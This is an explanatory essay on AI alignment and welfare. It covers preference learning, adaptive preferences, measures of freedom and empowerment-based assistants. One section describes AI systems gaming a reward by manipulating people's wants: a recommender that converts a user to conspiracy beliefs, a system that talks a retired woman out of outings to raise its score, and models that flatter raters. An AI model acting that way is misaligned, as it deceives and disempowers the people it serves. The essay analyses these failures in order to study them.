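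P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

At β = 0 the woman chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the better option. The formula for reward models sets β to 1. It can also be used to estimate differences in utility from her choices. If she picks plan A over plan C 73 percent of the time, A's utility is about 1 higher than C's. If she picks C over B 88 percent of the time, C's is about 2 higher than B's. A's utility is therefore about 3 higher than B's, so she should pick A over B about 95 percent of the time, although nobody has asked her to compare the two.

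The weakness is in the assumption about mistakes. Reversing the signs of β and every utility leaves all the probabilities the same. The woman's choices therefore fit two explanations equally well: she loves her home and chooses sensibly, or she hates it and reliably chooses what she hates. The data can't rule out the second explanation, even though nobody believes it. People also don't make mistakes at random. They fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they answer differently when a question is reworded.

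*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests modelling people as making good use of limited time and attention. A system would then give more weight to a decision the woman thought about for a week than to one she made in a few minutes. This seems a clear improvement, and it moves the target partway from revealed preferences toward informed ones.

### What preferences leave out

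Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have deeper objections to what they call the preferentist approach. One is that a preference is only a ranking, without the reasons behind it. Suppose the woman prefers her house to the flat. She might love her garden or be afraid of lifts. The ranking is the same either way, but if a ground-floor flat becomes available, a system given only the ranking can't predict whether she would want it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about training on human feedback, which treats a rater's deep moral commitment the same as her passing taste.

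Another objection is that some values may have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better. She may also not think they are equally good, because then an extra hundred pounds a year on one side should settle the choice, and it doesn't. No utility function can represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A single scale may therefore fail for choices between freedom and stability, where designers most need it.

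Some decision theorists reply that a rational person must be able to rank all her options, because otherwise people could exploit her. Suppose the woman can't rank her house against the flat. She might swap the house for the flat, and then, because she can't rank those two either, swap the flat for the same house with a leaking roof, which is plainly worse than what she started with. But as the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have argued, she can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. So the gaps in her preferences aren't necessarily a fault that a helpful system should correct. If the system has to score the two lives anyway, it may steer her firmly toward one even though she prefers neither.

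The third objection is that some preferences shouldn't count. Expected utility theory covers how to pursue a set of preferences, but not whether they are worth pursuing. This is a serious problem for a system that will act on whatever its user wants, including revenge, but less serious for a theory of welfare. John Rawls imagined a brilliant man whose only aim in life is to count blades of grass. A desire theorist can accept that counting grass is good for him, and say that anyone who finds it a waste is judging his life by something other than how good it is for him. Satisfying even a cruel desire could be good for the person who has it, though nobody should help him do it.

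### Standards for assistants, and thicker models of value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still have AI systems learn from preferences. When buying groceries or planning a trip, people are willing to trade cost against quality, so a single score does little harm. For an assistant that helps with a person's whole life, they propose training it to meet the standards of a good assistant. This assistant admits when it is unsure what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It pays attention to the values behind the user's requests, leaves room for those values to change, and won't help the user hurt people.

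They also point out that developers already do something like this. A rater who compares two replies is usually judging which is more helpful or less harmful, not which she would enjoy more, so her answers are evidence about a standard. This is a sensible way to design an assistant, but it doesn't answer the desire theorist's question, which is what makes a person's life go well. A doctor can know from her professional standards how to treat a patient without knowing that about the patient, and an assistant told to respect the woman's values still has to work out what they are.

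In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) try to fill that gap with what they call thick models of value. They argue that preferences mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or afraid of what her parents will think. Written principles, on the other hand, too easily admit slogans. A thick model restricts what can count as a value without dictating which values people should have. It might exclude things people want only as a means, such as wealth, or require that a value has actually guided someone through a real situation. It might favour values that still seem right from many points of view, or accept a new value only if it corrects an error or omission in an old one.

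One such method, moral graph elicitation, has a language model interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to when wording a reply, such as whether it is kind or supportive, rather than which recommendation they would prefer, a question on which they would split. Applied to the retired woman, the method might reveal that she cares about being someone her friends can rely on, which a record of car journeys would not show. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

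Defenders of preferences can reasonably reply to much of this by pointing out that economists already exclude choices people make because of addiction, and that some philosophers count only desires a person wants to have. Edelman and colleagues answer that deciding which conditions make a choice unreliable requires a view about what is good for people, which the theory was supposed to avoid. That is a fair criticism of any claim that preferences are neutral, but most of these objections are about using rankings and choices as data. A desire theorist can agree that clicks are poor evidence of what someone wants, that people have reasons for their desires, and that some desires can't be measured on a common scale. The theorist would have to give up the convenient single number, but could still hold that what is good for a person depends on what that person wants.

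### Sour grapes

A harder problem for the desire theorist is that people's wants adjust to what they can get. The political theorist Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences, and named the problem after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster's *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) points out that, if only wants matter, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't make him worse off, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his lack of desire is a poor reason to keep them from him.

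Elster defines an adaptive preference by how it forms, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains. A person drops a wish, without noticing, because it hurts to want what she can't have. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with what deprived people go without. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which discusses young people who had turned down higher education, describes Sen and Nussbaum's concern as self-abnegation, a habit of putting oneself last. A woman who has never had enough to eat may say she is content with her share, and she will then score well on a measure of satisfied wants.

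Defenders reply that most people in such conditions prefer them only to the alternatives they know about, and would choose something better if it were on offer. A desire theorist can then say that these people are badly off because they can't get what they would want more. A second reply is that when someone's tastes really have changed, she may well be better off getting what she now likes. The first reply seems right about many cases of poverty, but it doesn't help with someone whose wants have shrunk so far that she would refuse the better option.

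Wanting less is not always a misfortune. Epicurus recommended it, and a man who stops wanting to play professional football at 35 is probably being sensible. Whether wanting less is harmful may depend on whether the person came to terms with the facts himself or someone else arranged both the facts and his reaction to them.

### When the system can change what people want

An AI system rewarded for satisfying people does better if they want things that are easy to provide. Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, two of the four researchers who proposed the assistance game, later helped to work out what happens when θ can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a man called Bob whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he rates this −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he rates it +100.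 If doing nothing scores zero, influencing him gives a total score of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that looks three or more steps ahead and scores each step by what Bob wants at the time will therefore convert him.

The same thing can happen when the system makes someone want less. Suppose the retired woman wants 16 outings a week, and the system's weekly score is the share of the outings she wants that she actually gets. It could arrange 12 every week. Or it could spend four weeks discouraging her, by mentioning the traffic and how tired she looked on Tuesday. In each of those weeks she gets 8 of the 16 outings she wants, and after that she wants only 4 a week and gets them all. The table gives the totals for a year, assuming that she wouldn't mind having more outings than she wants.

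| What the system does | Scored by what she wants each week | Scored by her original wants | Scored by her reduced wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranges 12 outings a week | 39 | 39 | 52 |
| Talks her out of wanting them | 50 | 14 | 52 |

The system talks her out of it because 50 is more than 39. But this outcome is much worse by her original wants and no better by her reduced ones, so she has no reason to choose it either before or after the change. The system gains only by switching from her original wants to her reduced ones partway through the year.

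If the system counted the number of satisfied wants rather than the share, it would arrange the 12 outings, but it could also raise its score by giving her new wants that are easy to satisfy. Derek Parfit imagined someone offering to inject you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which he will always supply. You would satisfy one more strong desire every day, but hardly anyone would accept. Heathwood suggests that a desire theorist could count only things that truly appeal to a person, not things she merely feels driven to get. That would exclude the drug, but the system could still raise its score by giving her a real enthusiasm for something it could easily provide.

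Planning over a shorter period helps in some cases. In the outings example, discouraging her only becomes worthwhile after eight weeks, so a system that planned just a month ahead wouldn't do it. But Carroll and colleagues show that short horizons encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which attracts attention at first but reduces trust later.

Another option is to judge outcomes by what the woman wanted at the start. This would protect her outings, but if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changed his mind. This approach can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep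 him there. Judging by what people want at the end is even worse, because it rewards any influence they later approve of. Ordinary training on human feedback resembles this, because raters judge a reply after reading it, and a model can gain by winning them over, for example with flattery.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious to be useful. The most cautious lets a system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Talking the woman out of her outings would fail this test, assuming she would manage more than a few by herself. Arranging 12 might pass. But if the system could also turn her into someone who hated going out, that version of her would object to the 12, and the system might have to do nothing. The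 rule therefore becomes more restrictive as a system gets better at changing people.

A survey at the end of the year would favor the wrong choice. The woman who lost interest in going out would report that she gets everything she wants, while the woman with 12 outings would still want 4 more. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that measuring whether people's expressed preferences are satisfied can't distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that has shaped them. Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (August 2026) applies this to economics, arguing that the more power a system has over what people want, the less their choices show about their welfare and the more designers need other evidence. The argument is conceptual, with no data on how much present systems change people's wants, but the outings example requires only a system that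 is scored on satisfaction and runs for a year.

Ruan would also ask whether people have meaningful options, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. For the retired woman, that means checking whether the car still starts and whether anyone would take her to choir if she asked.

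## Freedom as the goal: why it may matter in itself, and how to count it

How much the retired woman wants to go out doesn't affect whether her car starts. A system that talked her out of her outings could raise its score for satisfying her wants, but not a score based on where she is able to go. Isaiah Berlin revised his account of freedom for a similar reason. His lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants, which implied that a slave could become free by learning to want nothing his master forbade. He later came to think that freedom depends on how many options a person has, whether or not they want to take them.

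### Three meanings of freedom

Berlin mainly defended freedom from interference. In this sense, a person is free to the extent that other people don't stop her from acting, so someone who merely lacks the strength to do something isn't unfree to do it. He contrasted this with the ideal of being one's own master, which he thought rulers could abuse by claiming to know what a person's "real" self wanted and forcing it on her.

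Amartya Sen holds that freedom requires more than not being stopped, because a person may still be unable to act. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) follows Sen in defining capabilities as people's real freedom to do and be the things they value and have reason to value, such as singing in a choir or being well fed. A bicycle helps only someone who can ride it, so we can't tell what a person is able to do just from what she owns or what the law allows.

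In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defined freedom as the absence of arbitrary power over a person, including power that nobody uses. A slave with a kind master may be able to do nearly everything he likes, but Pettit considered him unfree because the master could stop him at any moment without answering to anyone.

These three meanings give different answers about whether the woman is free to go to choir practice, nine miles away.

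| Her situation | Does anyone interfere? | Can she get there? | Could someone stop her at will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has no car, and no bus runs | No | No | No |
| Her nephew lends her his car, but could take it back on a whim | No | Yes | Yes |
| The licensing authority bans her from driving at night, after an eye test she can appeal against, so she takes a taxi | Yes | Yes | No |

Plan C, in which the system does nearly everything, leaves her in much the same position as borrowing her nephew's car, except that the company running the system has the power to take the help away. Some critics of Pettit say that such power is bad only because someone might use it. On their view, if the nephew is very unlikely to take the car back, she has lost very little, and what she has lost is stability rather than freedom. Pettit answers that people who depend on someone's goodwill have to keep earning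 it. The woman may feel she has to laugh at her nephew's jokes and avoid talking about politics. That seems a real loss, and a system that tracked only whether she got to choir would not detect it.

### Whether freedom is part of welfare

A hedonist can value any of these freedoms as a means to feeling good. To show that freedom is good for people in itself, we would need a case where losing it makes a life worse even though the person feels just as good.

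John Stuart Mill called a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-being". He argued that people exercise their judgement only when they make choices, and that judgement, like a muscle, develops only with use. Other people might guide a man along a good path and keep him out of harm, but Mill asked what such a man would be worth as a human being. This is a good argument against plan C, since the woman will probably get worse at planning her weeks if she stops doing it. But it is partly an argument for choice as a means of developing judgement, and it supports giving her decisions that need thought more than it supports giving her many options, since she could exercise her judgement fully on four serious choices a week.

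Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), valued autonomy, by which he meant being part author of one's own life. He imagined a man trapped in a pit for life, with enough food and no great discomfort, who decides only such things as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. He also imagined a woman on a desert island where a fierce animal constantly hunts her, so that all her decisions are about survival. Neither has much autonomy, even though the man could choose among thousands of trivial options.

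Raz thought that people need autonomy to live well in societies where they are expected to choose their own work, homes and spouses, because choosing is part of what makes those things valuable there. He didn't claim that people need it in every society. His argument is persuasive about marriage but less so about routine tasks, such as booking a boiler service.

Sen compared a man who is fasting with a man who is starving. They may be equally undernourished, but the fasting man could eat, and Sen argued that choosing not to is part of what makes it a fast. If someone secretly emptied his larder, his days would feel the same, but he would no longer be giving up food he could have had. A hedonist has to say that he has lost nothing. A desire theorist can agree with Sen that the choice matters, if the man wanted to go without food by choice. So the example is better evidence against hedonism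 than it is for the view that freedom is good even for people who don't care about it.

It can also matter who does the choosing. Foster describes Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. In one version, society has already closed civil engineering, the job she would have liked best, to women. In another, her village presses her to adopt a local chieftain's preferences, and in a third, an official chooses for her. Even if she would have become a teacher anyway, knowing how it happened may change how well we think things turned out for her. An AI assistant could do any of these things to a user, by leaving activities off a list, trying to change what the user wants, or booking something without asking.

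### The value of options nobody uses

Economists usually value a set of options by the best one in it. By this standard, Jill is equally well off whether civil engineering is the only career open to her or she chooses it from twenty. Since she gets the same job either way, it is hard to say how having the other nineteen options benefits her.

One answer is that she may not yet know what she will want. Suppose the retired woman thinks there is a 60 percent chance she will prefer choir next winter and a 40 percent chance she will prefer swimming. Whichever she prefers will be worth 10 to her, and the other will be worth 4. Keeping only her place in the choir has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, while keeping both has an expected value of 10. So the place at the pool is worth 2.4 to her now, although she will probably never use it.

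This argument gives options value without assuming that freedom matters in itself, but that value comes entirely from uncertainty about what the woman will prefer. As Foster notes, if her preferences were fixed and known, the other options would add nothing on the economists' view. So the better a system can predict her preferences, the less reason the argument gives for keeping her options open. If the system could already predict with certainty that she would prefer choir, it could give up her place at the pool without counting that as a loss.

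Having more options can also harm people. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin pointed out in the 1980s that choosing takes effort and that people become responsible for what they could have chosen. Once someone offers the woman a serviced flat, her children can ask why she is refusing it, and she now has to justify staying in her house.

### The evidence on choice overload

Psychologists have mostly studied a simpler harm, that people given too many options choose badly, regret their choice or don't choose at all. In a well-known experiment from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam-tasting table in a grocery store. Thirty percent of the shoppers who saw 6 jams bought a jar, compared with 3 percent of those who saw 24.

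Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average choice-overload effect of almost zero (0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12). Results varied a lot between experiments, in both directions. Published papers were somewhat more likely than unpublished ones to report overload. When Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in a German supermarket, he found no overload. People who knew the products well or already had clear preferences tended to do better with more options.

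In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analyzed 99 results covering 7,202 people and reached a different conclusion. They found more overload when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they liked, or people mainly wanted to save effort. Once they took these factors into account, the overall effect was significant.

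Both findings could be right if satisfaction rises with the number of options up to some point and then falls, and if that point varies between people and situations. Experiments that compare numbers of options near that point should then disagree most, because more options will help in some and hurt in others. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, tested this prediction on most of the results that Chernev and colleagues had collected. They found the most disagreement where the smaller and larger sets averaged 10 to 12 options, which is good but indirect evidence that overload exists. They also re-examined an earlier experiment in which 611 people chose from sets of 12 to 72 chocolates. Satisfaction peaked somewhere between 24 and 50 chocolates, but standard tests had not detected overload.

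Outside the laboratory, people seem to complain more often of having too little choice than too much. Reutskaja and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Deprivation, Choice Overload, and Satisfaction with Choices Across Six Nations*, surveyed 7,436 people about six areas of consumer choice. In most areas and most countries, people typically had less choice than they wanted, and only Americans commonly reported having too much. Having too little choice was also more strongly associated with dissatisfaction than having too much. Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem* reports overload rates of 6 percent in Russia and 5 percent in India. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* describes a separate experiment in which people offered 4 or 16 mental-health exercises were more satisfied with their decision than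 people offered only one, and seemed more likely to try an exercise.

None of this is a good reason to limit the woman to plan B's four activities. She knows her activities well and mostly knows which she likes, and more options tend to help under those conditions. The experiments also varied how many options people had to look through, and a system can reduce that number without removing any options. It could suggest five activities on Monday morning and keep the other eleven available.

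### A proof that ends in counting

An AI system that aims to promote freedom must be able to tell which of two plans offers more of it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a ranking that met three conditions.

1. All sets with only one option offer equal freedom, because none of them offers any choice.
2. Adding an option to a one-option set increases freedom.
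3. Adding the same new option to two sets leaves their order unchanged, and so does removing an option they share.

They also assumed that the ranking is consistent, so that if one set offers at least as much freedom as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, the first offers at least as much as the third. They proved that the only ranking that meets all these requirements is the one that orders sets by how many options they contain.

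The proof begins with sets of the same size. By condition 1, a set containing only choir offers the same freedom as a set containing only swimming. By condition 3, they remain equal when we add the library, or any other options, to both. So exchanging choir for swimming never changes how much freedom a set offers, and the same is true for any other two options. We can turn any set into any other set of the same size by exchanging one option at a time, so all sets of the same size offer equal freedom.

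We can also compare sets of different sizes. By condition 2, choir and swimming together offer more freedom than choir alone, and by condition 3 this is still true when we add the same further options to both sides. Removing an option therefore always reduces freedom. To compare plan A's 16 activities with plan C's 8, we can remove activities from plan A until 8 are left. Each removal reduces her freedom, and the remaining 8 offer exactly as much as plan C's 8, so plan A offers more freedom than plan C. By the same reasoning, plan C offers more than plan B, which has 4.

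The theorem only ranks plans by how much freedom they offer. It doesn't imply that plan A offers twice as much freedom as plan C, so it can't show how much comfort the extra eight activities are worth. Empowerment formulas in AI research often amount to the logarithm of a count like this, which the theorem allows but doesn't require.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle", and their result is best read as a warning, because three conditions that each seem reasonable together imply that it makes no difference what the options are. A system that followed the rule could replace the woman's drive to her daughter's house with trips to two different cash machines and report that she had become freer. Charles Taylor raised a similar problem in 1979 by comparing Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. If we count the individual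 acts that each country restricts, Albania might count as the freer country.

Foster weakened the conditions to find the source of the problem. If condition 2 requires only that a second option never reduces freedom, the only new possibility is a ranking on which all sets are equal. If condition 3 also covers only adding options, and not removing them, we can count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. With a limit of 8, plans A and C would tie. But the quality of the options still makes no difference, so condition 1 must be responsible. It implies that a woman who can go only to her daughter's house is exactly as free as a woman who can go only to the dentist.

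### Repairing the count

Sen objected to measuring freedom by counting options because three dreadful options would count as just as much freedom as three good ones. Some proposed repairs address a different fault, that near-duplicate options each count in full.

*Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) describes a way to measure diversity by sorting options into groups whose members are all similar to each other and counting the smallest number of groups needed. Suppose 11 of plan A's activities are errands, which form one group, and the other 5 are all different. Plan A then has 6 groups. If plan C's 8 activities are all different, it has 8 groups and ranks higher. But if someone sorts the errands into four kinds, plan A has 9 groups and again ranks higher. Bossert and colleagues suggest leaving such decisions to objective judgement or social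 norms. Either way, someone has to decide whether chatting to the butcher is the same kind of activity as collecting a prescription, and that depends on what matters about going out.

The method can also give no weight to the option the woman most wants. Suppose water aerobics is similar to both swimming and dancing, but swimming and dancing aren't similar to each other. The three activities form two groups, and so do swimming and dancing alone, so under this method the aerobics class adds nothing to her freedom even if it is her favourite. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing the range that options cover. Designers would then have to choose which features to include in the range, such as distance, cost or company. Sen's objection still applies to any measure of diversity, since prison, exile and losing a leg are very different from one another.

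A more promising repair is to ask what a reasonable person might prefer. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential if removing it would reduce freedom. On one interpretation, an option is essential when it would be the best available under at least one preference a reasonable person might have. To compare two sets, they combine them and count how many of the combined set's essential options come from each. This answers Sen's objection, because no reasonable person would choose a dreadful option when good ones are also available, so the dreadful set scores zero and the good set scores at least one.

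Unfortunately, the ranking can be circular. Suppose that any reasonable person would prefer lunch with the woman's daughter to visiting any of three cafés, but that reasonable people could disagree about everything else. The three cafés beat choir and swimming by 3 to 2. Choir and swimming beat lunch by 2 to 1. But lunch beats the cafés by 1 to 0, because no reasonable person would choose a café if lunch with her daughter were available. A system choosing among these three sets would find each one worse than another.

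Foster discusses a stricter rule that avoids circular rankings. One set offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good according to every preference under consideration. But this rule leaves many sets unranked. If even one reasonable person would prefer bridge at the serviced flat to all 16 activities in plan A, the system can't use the rule to rank plan A above plan B in freedom.

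Both rules depend heavily on who counts as reasonable. Designers might think that no reasonable person of 78 would want to drive along the coast at night. The system could then take that option away from the woman without recording any loss of freedom, even if she used it most. Mill would have objected strongly, because the first options lost would be those that only an eccentric would choose.

Designers need a view about which preferences are worth providing for, because considering only the person's own preferences, or every possible preference, doesn't solve the problem. As Foster shows, the strict rule with a single set of preferences reduces to the economists' view that only the best option matters. If we allow every logically possible preference, each option is the best one for somebody, and counting the options that matter gives the same result as Pattanaik and Xu's simple count. Sen's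 definition of capability also requires a view about which preferences matter, because it covers only what people have reason to value. He wanted public discussion to settle what that includes, while Martha Nussbaum drew up a list.

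## AI systems built to widen people's options

Some AI researchers have tried to avoid judging which options are worth having by building systems that widen what a person can do, whatever she turns out to want. Most of this work uses a measure called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *Empowerment* (2005). It measures how much control any agent, living or artificial, has over its surroundings.

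### Freedom measured in bits

The idea is to treat a person's actions as a message and the later state of the world as what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that her actions can carry about that later state:

max over p(a) of Σ p(a) · p(s | a) · log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]

Here p(a) is how often she takes action a, p(s | a) is the chance that state s follows that action, and p(s) is the overall chance of s. Suppose the retired woman stands in a hall with two doors, one to the garden and one to the street. If she picks each door half the time, each destination has an overall chance of 1/2. Once we know which door she picked, the chance of the destination behind it is 1. The base-2 logarithm of 1 ÷ 1/2 is 1, so her choice carries one bit. If both doors opened onto the street, her choice would not affect where she ended up, and she would have zero bits.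 If a machine worked the doors for her, she would have about 0.53 bits if it opened the wrong one 10 percent of the time, and zero if it did so half the time.

The formula takes the maximum over all the ways she might choose, so her habits don't affect the result. Even if she has used the street door every day for years, she still has one bit of empowerment, because she could use the other door. When she can reach every option for certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of Pattanaik and Xu's count, so 16 activities give 4 bits, 8 give 3 and 4 give 2.

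The main attraction of this approach is that people don't have to tell the system what they want. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) complained in a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, that designers otherwise have to invent and adjust a new utility function for each case. An assistance game avoids some of that work, but the machine still has to learn what the person wants.

Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to measure an agent's control over its own situation. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani discussed having a robot increase a human's empowerment instead. The measure is hard to compute, so later researchers looked for substitutes. Du and colleagues (2020) simulated random actions by the person and measured how much the end results varied, as Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*.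 Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) counted the states that another agent could reach. Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate a variant called effective empowerment.

Effective empowerment measures the information carried by the actions a person actually takes, whereas empowerment uses the mix of actions that would carry the most information. Effective empowerment is easier to estimate, but it measures something different. A woman who can leave by either of two doors but always uses the street door has one bit of empowerment and zero effective empowerment.

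### An assistant that stops when there is a decision to make

These early systems mostly worked in simple grid worlds and video games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to coding assistants, which suggest the next piece of a program as someone types. These assistants often annoy programmers by suggesting too much. The programmer accepts a large block of code, then has to find and fix the one wrong assumption in it.

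Ellis and colleagues developed a method called Empower. They reasoned that predictable text carries little information about what the finished program will do, so an assistant can write it without taking much control away from the programmer.

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how likely the text after the cut is, multiplying the probabilities of successive pieces.
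3. Find the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the threshold is 1/16 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.05. The first three together have a probability of 0.65, but adding the fourth reduces it to 0.03, below the threshold. The assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer, without anyone having to rate its suggestions.

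In the user study, 18 people attempted a Python problem alone for 25 minutes and then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was a small language model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions. Seventy-eight percent said they would rather use the Empower assistant. They accepted 8.08 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 percent of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted (9.56 versus 12.91 per suggestion). The Empower assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. Sixty-one percent found its suggestions more relevant, but with so few people that difference could easily be due to chance.

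Some of this preference may be for a quieter assistant, but the simulated tests, in which a language model played the programmer, suggest that there is more to it. When an untrained assistant was limited to very short suggestions, they were sometimes almost as acceptable as Empower's, but the simulated programmer solved fewer problems. All the tests used competitive programming puzzles, which differ a lot from ordinary software work.

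It is less clear that the method protects the decisions that matter. The unpredictability of a piece of text sets only an upper limit on its influence. The name a programmer gives a variable may be hard to guess but make no difference. Predictable choices can also be important. The retired woman visits her daughter every Sunday, so a system built on this principle could arrange the visit without asking her. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that take predictable actions automatically. The better such a system predicted her, the more of her life it would run. She might be glad to have the train tickets booked, but if Raz is right about the value of being part author of one's own life, at some point she would lose something.

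### The chance of attaining each possible goal

Heitzig and Potham started again from the idea that power is the ability to attain a wide range of goals, an approach inspired by Sen's work on capabilities. Their revised proposal of August 2026, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, builds an objective in stages.

For every goal g a person might have, the system first estimates C(g), the chance that she would attain g if she tried, with a reduction for delay. The estimate doesn't depend on which goals she actually has. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because they think people's goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour. But the system does need a model of how she would act if she had each goal, including the mistakes she would make.

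It then combines these chances into her power, in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, can reach four outcomes, but each with a probability of at most 1/2. Her power is log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Without the squares, she would also have 1 bit, and the measure would treat choosing between gambles as equal to choosing between certain results.

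Heitzig and Potham derive this form from conditions that a measure of power should meet. One is that power increases when some of the chance of attaining an unlikely goal moves to a likelier one. Another is that power over two unrelated parts of life adds up. Together with some more technical conditions, the first requires an exponent greater than 1 and the second requires the logarithm. They set the exponent to 2 for symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain then has log₂ k bits of power, and a person who has no say, with each outcome having a chance of 1/k, has minus log₂ k bits.

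We can apply the formula to the woman's three plans by treating each activity as a goal and the chance that her arrangements last as the chance of attaining it. For plan A, 16 × 0.80² = 10.24, which has a logarithm of 3.36.

| Plan | Activities | Chance of lasting | Power if everything were certain | Power by Heitzig and Potham's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: her own home, and she still drives | 16 | 0.80 | 4.00 bits | 3.36 bits |
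| B: a serviced flat with a fixed routine | 4 | 0.95 | 2.00 bits | 1.85 bits |
| C: her own home, and the system does nearly everything | 8 | 0.90 | 3.00 bits | 2.70 bits |

Plan A still offers the most freedom, but its lead over plan C falls from 1 bit to 0.66 bits. It would lose that lead if its chance of lasting dropped below about 0.64. So this measure of freedom already includes part of what we have called stability. Designers who used it and then added a separate bonus for reliable arrangements would count the same risk twice.

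The exponent also acts as a weight, so whoever picks it decides how much range a person should give up for reliability. With an exponent of 1, plan A would stay ahead of plan C until plan A's chance of lasting fell below 0.45. With an exponent of 6, plan C would already be slightly ahead. The symmetry argument for an exponent of 2 is unrelated to how much range this woman would give up.

### Putting the least powerful first

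If a system affects several people, it has to combine their power somehow. Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum is over people and ξ, which is greater than zero, sets how much inequality counts. Suppose ξ is 1, the woman has 1 bit and her neighbour has 3. The total is 0.68. Giving the neighbour another bit raises it to 0.83, but giving the bit to the woman raises it to 1.42. If ξ is 2, then among people who have one bit each, no gain to three of them, however large, makes up for taking the last bit from a fourth.

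The remaining stages combine power over time and across possible futures, giving extra weight to the periods and outcomes in which people have least. Under plan A, all 16 activities depend on her house and her car, so she has a 20 percent chance of losing everything at once. The power formula gives the same 3.36 bits as it would if each activity had its own separate 20 percent chance of ending and she could expect to keep about 13 of them. The later stage scores plan A lower than that case because it penalises a future in which she has almost nothing.

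Finally, the system takes higher-scoring actions more often, to a degree the designers set, but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham expect the measure to miss some things that matter about power, and they think fully maximising it would push those things to extremes.

### What such a system would probably do

Heitzig and Potham work out what their objective implies in some simple cases, including how many options to offer. Suppose that when the woman picks from a list, she is seven times as likely to choose the option she means as any particular wrong one. With 6 options, she gets what she means 58 percent of the time and her power is 1.03 bits, the highest for any number of options. With 16, she gets it only 32 percent of the time and her power falls to 0.70 bits. A system maximising ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as possible, so their objective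 is an improvement, and it fits the evidence that more options help people who know what they like.

The system would also check instructions before acting on them. If a person makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and waiting does her little harm, it would ask her once to confirm and then obey. It would make binding promises about how it will respond to her, since she can plan better when she knows what it will do. Heitzig and Potham also expect it to follow social norms and usually to share resources equally, though they haven't analysed those cases formally.

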